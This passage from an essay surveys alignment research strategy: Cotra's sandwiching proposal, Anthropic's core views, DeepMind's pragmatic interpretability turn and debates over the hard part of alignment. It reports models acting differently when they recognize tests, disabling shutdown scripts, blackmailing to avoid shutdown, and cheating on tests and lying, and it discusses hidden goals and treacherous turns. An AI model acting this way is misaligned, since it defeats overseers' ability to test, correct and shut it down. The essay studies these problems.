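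Hubinger doubted that building useful systems was good practice. He thought most of the effort in making a model give good medical advice would go into engineering specific to medicine, whereas researchers who worked directly on getting models to say everything they knew could try ideas faster. He compared this to Go, where researchers learn a lot about AI by solving the game with general methods but very little by building in knowledge of Go. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that she did not want them to polish products. She also feared that a slogan like "make GPT-3 honest" would lead people to correct errors that anybody could spot. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, though he still worried about "useless product engineering". Both regarded the summarization project as a good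 example of what they wanted, so they disagreed less about the research than about how to describe it to newcomers.

Those newcomers were a large part of Cotra's case. She guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months and then work under someone with good research judgement. Conceptual work is foggy, and many people cannot make progress on it. Funders would also find it easier to judge whether an experimental paper had achieved anything. She thought the work could eventually absorb a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1 or 5 per cent. But recruitment helps with the hard part only if some of these people move on to it, or at least work for someone who keeps it in view. A commenter expected jobs and prestige to pull almost all newcomers into experiments that had less and less to do with alignment.

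The money could also do harm if impressive demonstrations encouraged investors to put more into making AI powerful. Cotra estimated that total spending on AI was about 100 times spending on the kind of alignment work she proposed. An extra dollar for that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the alignment work. She thought that unlikely, though the concern reduced her enthusiasm. A moderator who featured the post on the forum was not reassured, because they thought the alignment community's choices had sometimes had effects a hundred times larger than its size would suggest.

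Experiments can also expose wrong ideas. In the summarization project, researchers trained a second model to predict which summaries people would prefer, then optimized the summaries to score well with it. When they optimized too hard, the summaries became strange, repetitive and offensive, which showed that a higher predicted score doesn't always mean a better summary. They then added a penalty for straying too far from summaries that people had written. Cotra hoped for similar tests of ideas from conceptual research, such as iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI model, and the model then learns to imitate the whole team.

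This benefit is limited to ideas that make predictions about existing models. Failures are also more informative than successes. If a technique fails with a weak model for reasons that a stronger model would not remove, researchers can drop it, but if it succeeds, the model may have been too weak to cause trouble. Wentworth had low expectations for sandwiching but thought it worth attempting because its failures might lead directly to the conceptual progress he considered necessary.

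Working on easy problems may also reveal the hard part early. Cotra's critics worried most about a "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that has been hiding its goals acts on them. She admitted that her projects were not designed to uncover this, but she thought "mini-treachery" would probably come first, in models too weak to do much damage, and that researchers experienced with large models could look for it where it was most likely. She also pointed out that no other research that seemed as tractable addressed the problem directly, and that a significant part of the danger came from more ordinary failures. Her hope depends on a mild form of the problem appearing before the fatal one, and on people recognizing it in time to respond. Yudkowsky expected that even a working method for reading an AI's thoughts might provide only "a couple of warning lights" before people went ahead anyway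 and died.

### Anthropic's argument from uncertainty

Cotra was arguing for one kind of research, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) extends similar reasoning to a whole company. Anthropic believes that science and engineering rarely move quickly without close contact with the thing they study, and that researchers need to keep checking their ideas against some ground truth. In its view, there are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to survey by thought alone, and people who try may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. The company still sees a place for theory, but expects good experiments to improve it.

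Anthropic also thinks the experiments require the most advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only with large models. Anthropic acknowledges that research meant to make AI safer may therefore speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. It also concedes that working on AI development may bias its picture of where AI is heading. The concession matters because the strategy requires a safety-minded company to keep building the kind of product Anthropic sells.

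The company's other argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic describes three kinds of scenario and asks what its research would contribute in each. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and research can help show that the resulting systems are safe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects its work to matter most in these scenarios. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, and the company's job is to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop. Work on making systems safer and measuring their safety is of some use in every scenario, so a researcher who does not know which one is real can justify this work without claiming that it will be enough.

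The argument is weakest in pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic treats the failure of safety techniques as a key sign that alignment is insoluble, but also warns that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, the techniques will keep succeeding until it is nearly too late to raise the alarm. Anthropic responds by assuming that it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. The more recent staff document that calls alignment unsolved is consistent with that policy. But current models would behave well in both optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, so their good behavior does little to distinguish the two scenarios.

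People concerned with AI safety often argue about whether RLHF counts as safety research, since it made chatbots more valuable. Anthropic believes it does, because later methods would have been impossible without it. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which an AI system's feedback, guided by written principles, replaces some of the human feedback. This is good evidence that solving one problem can help with the next. It is weaker evidence that this will help with the hard part, since each of these methods still works on models that people can more or less evaluate.

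### The comparison with language research

Critics of tractable work often call it streetlighting, meaning choosing a problem because it is easy to work on, not because its answer is needed. Wentworth made this charge against most of the alignment field in a 2024 post. One commenter agreed that the charge was fair for most of the work, but thought Wentworth was repeating a mistake from the history of AI.

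Progress on a hard problem often does not look, at first, like work on its hardest part. Many specialists in language and computer vision once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. They said the networks learned grammar but not meaning, or had no model of the world, so better results showed no progress toward real intelligence. The commenter thought this had been a reasonable belief, because the networks did struggle with simple reasoning, and sometimes still do. Yet the networks turned out to be a large step forward, while attempts to get at intelligence more directly did no better. The specialists had wrongly concluded that, because no network could yet do everything a human can, there had been no progress.

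The commenter argued that a few good projects can be enough, even if most easy work does not pay off. By the commenter's estimate, at least 90 per cent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for building general AI, yet the field still advanced alarmingly fast.

Wentworth replied that the problem was worse in alignment, because the most popular work was among the worst. The commenter answered that the same had been true in AI, where many academics disliked GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and almost nobody noticed an early paper showing how predictably language models improve with size. Wentworth then proposed testing whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed. He agreed that interpretability might pass, and thought it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had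 about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He rejected the commenter's other candidates, including scalable oversight, as "basically useless in practice", though he allowed that versions nobody was working on might be useful. In 2021 he had praised the strict form of sandwiching and expected most people to miss its point, so his opinion of the idea may have changed less than his opinion of what researchers had done with it.

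Another reader doubted the history, because many linguists had never changed their minds and were still publishing papers denying that language models understand language. If so, the episode shows that sceptics can hold out for a long time, but people still disagree about whether they were wrong.

The comparison is useful against anyone who thinks that work must attack the hard part directly to count as progress. It is much weaker evidence of how often indirect work succeeds, since the commenter chose a case in which it did. Progress was also easier to see in language research, because better translations showed that a network had improved, whatever was going on inside it. Alignment researchers can't rely on rising scores in the same way, since a model may score higher because it has recognized the test.

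## Two positions in between: tasks tied to a goal, and science led by curiosity

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, while auditing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one it deliberately took the most ethical action. To weaken this awareness, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that roughly corresponded to "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

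Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is an example of tying tasks to a goal. In it, the company's interpretability team, run by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses tractable problems by reasoning back from its goal, which is for the arrival of AGI to go well. Like Cotra, it wants measurable tasks on existing models. But it also warns, much as Wentworth does, that people can easily do research that makes no real progress, so it expects researchers to explain how their task connects to the goal.

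### Reasoning back from the goal

Researchers start with a theory of change, an account of how some research would help AGI go well. In the Sonnet example, the account is that people will need to know how well aligned future models are. They then choose a *north star*, a meaningful intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are tested. Because they can't experiment on future models, they also choose a *proxy task* that they can measure now and that should track progress toward the north star. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests was one such task. Researchers then ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the north star, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

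The team tries the simplest methods first and builds new ones only when those fail. It did this when it investigated models that resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems mattered more than shutting down. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the project there.

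In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that he had thought the resistance might be real, while his manager had always found it boring. The model accepted shutdown even when the researchers said they would delete it and replace it with a better one. This answer took little work and is fairly convincing, but it covers only one model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and the DeepMind team could not investigate those because OpenAI keeps them closed. The method also relies on models that reason in readable language, which Nanda called convenient but very fragile.

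Some projects start from curiosity, before anyone has a task in mind. The team allows this but sets a time limit in advance, ideally about two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that shows their findings are real, which can be as small as predicting the effect of a specific change to the model. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, they should move on, or extend the project once with a new limit. The time limit works as a kill criterion, a result agreed in advance that ends a project.

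When the best available proxy task is very poor, the team usually advises waiting until models improve enough to provide a better one. For example, future models might reason in strings of numbers instead of words. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but thinks researchers know too little about what they will look like to study them productively. By Hamming's standard, this is a problem without an attack. But anyone who expects a sharp left turn would find the advice to wait the most dangerous part of the method.

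### A year spent on sparse autoencoders

The team reached these views partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, a technique it had worked on for much of 2024. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which a single number usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each item will match a concept people can recognize.

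Researchers judged autoencoders largely by how accurately these few items reproduced the original list. The scores improved, and the technique still worked on the largest models. Yet the team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make a model's activations readable. Perfect reproduction would have been a wonderful result, but nobody knew what a smaller, nonzero error meant.

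The researchers learned more when they tested the autoencoders on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested the detectors on prompts unlike those in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work directly on the activations and take little compute. The team had predicted that a detector built from recognizable concepts would work better on unfamiliar cases.

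Researchers found much the same in a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results. They had also seemed promising for spotting misleading patterns and bad data, until simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers still thought it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of the technique, as long as nobody mistook its potential for what current autoencoders can do.

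Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In one project, students came across autoencoder features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Altering these features could make the model invent answers, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions. Another group found that autoencoders were better than the alternatives at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. The DeepMind team cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought they were not useful enough to justify the field's investment, but because of results like these it did not call them useless. In the Sonnet case, too, autoencoders did no better than the direction Lindsey's team got from a single pair of prompts.

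This history is good evidence that researchers should test a technique on a real task early. It is weaker evidence that complete reverse-engineering will fail, because a method can be poor at sorting prompts and still teach people how a network works. To argue that it will fail, the team points to other obstacles. Networks pack many concepts into the same activations and spread some concepts over several layers. When researchers disable one part, others compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which suggests that the error contains real information. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the clear structure.

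The team also considers time. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. According to Wiblin, Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium big deal. His team says the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good on proxy tasks, but it doesn't call for ambitious work to stop.

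### When the task drifts from the goal

A proxy task can mislead researchers in the same way as an autoencoder's accuracy score. The DeepMind team cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a badly chosen test and still miss real strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for such failures, try their methods on different data and replace a task when it stops measuring progress toward the north star.

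But they would find this hard to notice. The north star usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so researchers can't compare the task with the thing it represents. They can only compare one proxy with another. The team's own examples show that careful studies can still have problems. In one study it admires, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to find it. A small part of the data the colleagues received was obviously suspicious, so some of them could succeed with something close to a clever text search. The Sonnet result may also be flawed. The direction that researchers subtracted might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused some of the misbehaviour they found. The team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it.

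Researchers can force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is", a technique that currently works very well. One commenter worried that smarter models would recognize the trick, so results on present models would be weak evidence about later ones. The commenter suggested teaching a model about the trick and then comparing methods on that model. Someone replying for the post's side answered that such artificial models are useful for testing one narrow feature that people expect in future systems, but that a real model showing the problem is better when one is available.

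The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), worries about a different kind of drift. Researchers can judge interpretability work by what it teaches them about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure. yogesh thinks a field that uses both standards will end up using only the second, because an improved score is easier to recognize. Interpretability also takes more resources than simpler methods such as questioning a model, yet has to compete with them on the same tasks. The work that survives will then be whatever scored best, whether or not it taught researchers anything about the model.

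His example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the translator might describe something that is not there. yogesh concludes that the technique may neither provide understanding nor work as a safety tool. The concern is reasonable, but he bases it on Anthropic's list of limitations and gives no evidence of how often the translator is wrong.

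The DeepMind post answers part of yogesh's complaint, since the team accepts understanding as a result when researchers can test it. For example, researchers who think that one internal direction controls a model's refusals can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests. The post also lets researchers stay on one difficult problem for a long time, provided they give each approach about two weeks and then try another. That is sensible if two weeks is enough to see early signs that an approach works. The team concedes that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

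### Ambitious interpretability since the pivot

The team also asked whether it was just giving up, and answered "Maybe?" It had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on the goal of making AGI go well. Four days after the post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the original ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects AGI to be very different from current models, and argued that if people don't know why an alignment method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. He compared relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing random settings until the problem goes away.

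Gao argued that ambitious work can get feedback. Researchers can identify a circuit, the part of a network that they think produces a certain behaviour, replace everything outside it with average values, and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. Researchers have made progress by this measure. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

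They did this in small models trained from scratch to be easy to understand, so the comparison favors the new method. Gao guessed that they could extend the method to existing models, and hoped it would lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, the first and smallest model in the series that includes GPT-3. He admitted that full understanding might be impossible. A commenter was fairly sure it was, because an AI absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete explanations, the commenter saw little reason to call his work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

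Another commenter gave a better reason for continuing the ambitious programme. When developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model, they also reward the model for hiding from the tool, which limits how much they can rely on the tool. Deeper understanding might let them find and fix the underlying cause. The commenter thought ambitious work should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its present results look very limited.

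In 2026 the ambitious programme is still going, mostly on a small scale. Posts linking to Gao's essay include one from January about unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters and a June report on a workshop that applied statistical physics to the problem. The company Goodfire is more confident. It claims that interpretability will let developers steer a model's training, though so far this is the company's account of its own plans.

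Much of the newer work on large models uses other AI systems to explain them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that many dictionary items in autoencoders don't correspond to anything people can understand or use, and considers letting people question and edit models in ordinary language instead. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, recommends training a specialized AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, with the information passing through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This gives researchers a measurable task and should reward the assistant for understanding the whole model, but the people using it may understand only the list.

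Nanda's team has continued in its new direction. Joshua Engels, one of its collaborators, has written posts describing aims that include discovering new behaviours in a model during training or real use and finding their causes.

### Following curiosity

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to choosing research by its theory of change, its expected impact or its chance of paying off in ten years. He expected such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He said people can hardly ever state a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them.

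This objection also applies to Wentworth, who reasons back from the goal too but arrives at harder problems. A later reviewer of his *The Field of AI Alignment* found much of it insightful, but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if these are well enough developed, without trying to solve the problem directly. The reviewer also thought it somewhat counterproductive to see the field's purpose as solving one big problem rather than developing a deep scientific understanding.

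Bau (2025) answered Nanda in *In Defense of Curiosity* with a story about Galileo. In 1609, Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the instrument showed distant ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no obvious practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks AI gives people a similar chance to investigate what thinking is.

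A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would shed light on them. Bau agreed and edited the essay. Another reader added that people become curious when they see some prospect of a definite answer. With these corrections, Galileo also fits Medawar's advice, since he had an important question and a new instrument that might help answer it. He didn't need an account of how the answer would be useful.

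The DeepMind post contains some of the best evidence for this position. Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more. In another project, researchers he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. Only after finding an internal direction that seemed to correspond to it did they ask measurable questions, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick. Nanda's team concedes that this project might have gone nowhere if it had started from proxy tasks. The post's opening example of the proxy-task method therefore came from people who had not really followed it. The team credits Lindsey's success to unusually good taste and early access to new models, which it thinks most researchers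 lack.

### What curiosity would fund, and when it would stop

Ngo said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were approximately the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He looks for work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was aligned. Bau would fund studies of how models represent facts, functions and meaning, and more work on teaching people things that only AI systems have learned. A funder who relies on research taste would have to choose people more than projects, which is difficult with newcomers because they have no track record. The DeepMind team advises newcomers to start with a tentative task that they can change after a few days.

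Rohin Shah, who had commented on the DeepMind post before publication, replied that most progress comes from making things a bit better. He also thought that ordinary engineering should be able to improve the odds unless disaster or success is nearly guaranteed. Ngo puts the chance of disaster below 50 per cent, so Shah found it odd that he expected so little from engineering. Ngo answered that such work might reduce the risk with some luck, but that it could also do harm. His later essay *What just happened?* gives an example of the harm he fears. A colleague at OpenAI had justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly by arguing that looking things up would make models more honest. OpenAI then built ChatGPT on much of the same work, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo thinks people can always imagine a future in which the work they already want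 to do turns out to help.

That is a good reason to distrust theories of change, but curiosity can mislead people too. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and citing them leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing. Ngo's signs of good science describe what researchers hope a project will achieve, so a funder can't use them to decide when to stop paying for it. The DeepMind team agrees that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, though neither side offers figures.

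A researcher led by curiosity could still accept the smallest of DeepMind's tests, which is to predict what will happen when somebody changes the model. The prediction must be definite, but it doesn't require a theory of how the research will prevent a catastrophe. A funder could reasonably end a project that went on for years without producing a surprising prediction that turned out to be right.

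This test would not detect science that succeeds but makes things worse. One commenter told Ngo that curiosity about deep truths had produced AI, and with it the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, but that the field set this aside when it began pursuing higher scores by building larger networks. He admitted that a theory like his is easy to fit to past events.

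## Which part is the hard part

Advice to work on the hardest part is useful only to people who know which part that is. Soares and Wentworth both give this advice but describe the hard part differently. Researchers at AI companies tend to name other parts, and some people think time is the scarcest resource.

Evan Hubinger, who questioned Cotra's proposal in 2021 while he was at MIRI, now leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine and expects them to manage it.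 But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because developers have barely encountered the problems that first made people worry about alignment.

### Aiming an AI and understanding it

Soares thinks aiming an AI at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he called making AI aimable the lion's share of the problem, and added that he did not mean every practical AI would be neatly organized around a single objective. Yudkowsky's test case is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly takes great ability. Making strawberries and not something else shows that people can direct the AI, and stopping afterward shows that it accepts limits.

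If ordinary training produced an AI that passed this test, Soares would be wrong about how hard aiming is. But only a very powerful AI could take the test, and he has not named any experiment people could run this year that would change his mind.

People also disagree about how precise alignment has to be. On Yudkowsky and Soares's book site, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* grants that human concepts might get tangled up in an AI's drives, but describes caring in exactly the right way as a narrow target. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, says he thinks AIs with strange motivations might still be reliable enough to use, even in situations unlike their training. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs would turn down chances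 to seize power, but he shares their alarm at having to find out.

Wentworth's candidate, understanding agency and how networks work inside, overlaps with Soares's. In a 2023 discussion, Wentworth described choosing a goal and aiming at it as two sides of the same problem. A powerful mind would need to contain a concept that closely matches the human one, in a form the rest of its reasoning can be pointed at. An AI can answer moral questions well without meeting that condition. A reader of his *What is the alignment problem* praised him for trying to understand the problem before solving it, but thought he still hadn't specified what "aligned to human values" means.

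Wentworth would be wrong if developers could keep aligning much more capable systems without this understanding. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported some progress of that kind in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His team's best measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved twice in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Anthropic also added some training examples and prompts to stop its models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. This behaviour fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

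Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Models may recognize the tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did when Lindsey's team examined it. For the next model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made it more aware of tests, and the final version was less aware and less misaligned. That is decent evidence that the improvement was real, but it doesn't refute Wentworth. People can still read and understand what these models do, and Leike himself says his field is working "on easy mode".

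### Judging work that people cannot follow

Leike thinks the hard problem begins when models do things that people no longer understand. Much of his team's current work depends on people reading what models write to produce training data, find faults or decide if a change has helped. If people could not do this reading, he expects the work would feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

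Hubinger calls this problem outer alignment and thinks developers have not really encountered it yet. Some records of what models did are now so long that people need AI help to read them, but a patient reader could still follow each step.

Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on a version of the problem, tasks that are hard and have no clear-cut right answer, and Leike says it made little progress. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the tasks for which the team has reliable answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so its techniques have nothing to improve.

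Sandwiching is the obvious way to test this candidate, since it would suggest that the problem is manageable if weaker supervisors kept matching experts across many subjects. A commenter on Hubinger's post thought that researchers already had enough evidence of this. He argued, by something like mathematical induction, that developers have a well-aligned model, can use it to supervise a slightly smarter one, and can repeat the step as often as they need. Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working, but he pointed out that progress is exponential as well as smooth, so the steps get bigger. If ability on some invented scale doubles with each model, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, the gap each supervisor has to bridge grows from 10 to 20 to 40.

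### Systems that hide their aims

Hubinger worries more about a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons. He uses the term "inner alignment" for preventing this. In early 2024 he described three ways it could go wrong and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic.

He thought the least likely possibility was that pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, would produce a misaligned agent. He gave this 5 to 10 per cent, and has since reduced it to 1 to 5 per cent because larger models have remained predictors. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that later training would bring out a misaligned character from among the many that the model can imitate. This has happened, but so far the characters have been easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning.

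Hubinger expects misaligned characters in models to get harder to catch. A model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction, or it can imitate its best guess at how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave. Weak models imitate a superintelligence badly, so training doesn't favour that character. As models improve, the imitation performs better, and training may start to select it. Hubinger thinks that today's blackmailing models are imitating something close to the fictional villain. A commenter on his post objected that pre-training data contains hardly any examples of real misaligned superintelligence, so the model's guess would probably be incoherent.

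Hubinger gave his highest estimate, 20 to 25 per cent, to training on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time. Companies would make a lot of money from an AI that could run a business, and running a business well rewards gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training would produce a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that training would not change their goals. Training on results could not then correct them, because their results would already look right.

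The commenter accepted that most mathematically possible agents would do this, but pointed out that developers don't choose among them at random. They start from a model trained on human writing and teach it early to accept correction. They can also check more than the model's results, for example by reading its reasoning or using probes on its activations. In one experiment, probes had detected deception very well, but researchers had built the deception into that model.

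The two Anthropic researchers draw different conclusions from the same year. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous because models given a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and he wrote an internal memo about it. He now says the memo aged badly, and that there is solid evidence that developers can manage such problems while doing much more of this training. Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned. But he thinks developers have done too little training on long-term goals in the real world to learn much from the past year about the danger he fears most.

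Experiments could settle some of this. Hubinger wants to study the long-horizon problem next with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what they should find. If models didn't start to hide their goals after plenty of long-horizon training, Hubinger would have reason to lower his estimate. But the researchers would also have to show that they could catch a model that did hide its goals, or finding none would be weak evidence.

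The commenter was also optimistic because he thought people could fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. He thought no single new model would be able to take over the world. Hubinger agreed about that, but a misaligned model would not need to. People will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could align the successor to itself instead of to them.

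### Running out of time

Some people doubt that any technical problem is the bottleneck. One reply to Hubinger's post argued that people might well die even if alignment were only as hard as building the steam engine, unless governments and developers took the danger more seriously. Soares, who hopes for an international agreement, has also moved in this direction. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that the risk depends heavily on how much people try, and could fall to 7 per cent with enough political will and investment in safety.

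Time also matters in the more optimistic accounts. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which summarizes its author's intuitions, describes models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Leike warns that automated AI research could speed up progress and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

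Lack of time differs from the other candidates because more time would not by itself solve alignment. Extra years would help little if everyone spent them on the wrong problems, as Soares expected in 2022. They would also help less if researchers could learn what they need only from more capable models, as Anthropic believes is true of some dangers. If the field got a long delay and still made no progress, that would show that time was not the hard part.

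### Whether language models solved part of it

Some people think that one of the hard parts has already become much easier. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in October 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, responding to years of writing by MIRI about machines that do what they are told and not what people meant. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, somebody wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the magic that grants the wish can throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

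Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, released that year, usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. A developer could therefore ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He thought this was close to solving what MIRI called value identification, or specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In his reading, MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down such a function and to make an AI care about it. The first was turning out to be easier, so he thought MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

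He was careful to say that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

MIRI researchers replied that their argument had always been about what an AI would want. Yudkowsky added a note to his wishes essay saying it was about how the complexity of human values makes it harder to get them into an AI's preferences. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict people easily. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of such a machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can build one. Soares added that an AI would need to find goals that remain good when something very powerful pursues them, and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not give it such goals.

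Barnett's evidence supports both readings. One passage he quotes from MIRI's 2017 research agenda says that an AI clever enough to work out its makers' intentions must also be built to pursue them, which is what MIRI says it always meant. The same passage says that writing those intentions out in full is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. It then proposes that the AI learn them from data, as programs learn to recognize cats. So MIRI described specification as difficult, though it expected learning to solve the problem.

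Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early. In 2010, when somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky had answered "Well said." Barnett suspects they thought good language abilities would arrive too late to help with alignment.

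Barnett accepted one reader's attempt to state the disagreement more exactly. If human values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but a program can now refer to something close to them in a single line, by asking a language model what is good. Another reader replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found this unfair, since a language model inside an AI could follow all of its reasoning at full speed, which a stranger on the phone could not. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to make the AI act on the answers.

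Barnett said in the discussion that inner alignment seemed to be the hard part and that nobody had solved it. A year later he stood by his argument but admitted that careless wording had led people to misread him. Another reader, who reviewed the post, called it extremely important but not well executed, and thought the discussion had made essentially no progress.

For anyone who feared that AI would follow instructions too literally, the hard part has moved. Soares said in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he wrote, but that is no reason to expect smarter chimps to give up their hunger drives for the sake of genetic fitness. He said this before GPT-4, which makes it more credible than an explanation offered afterwards.

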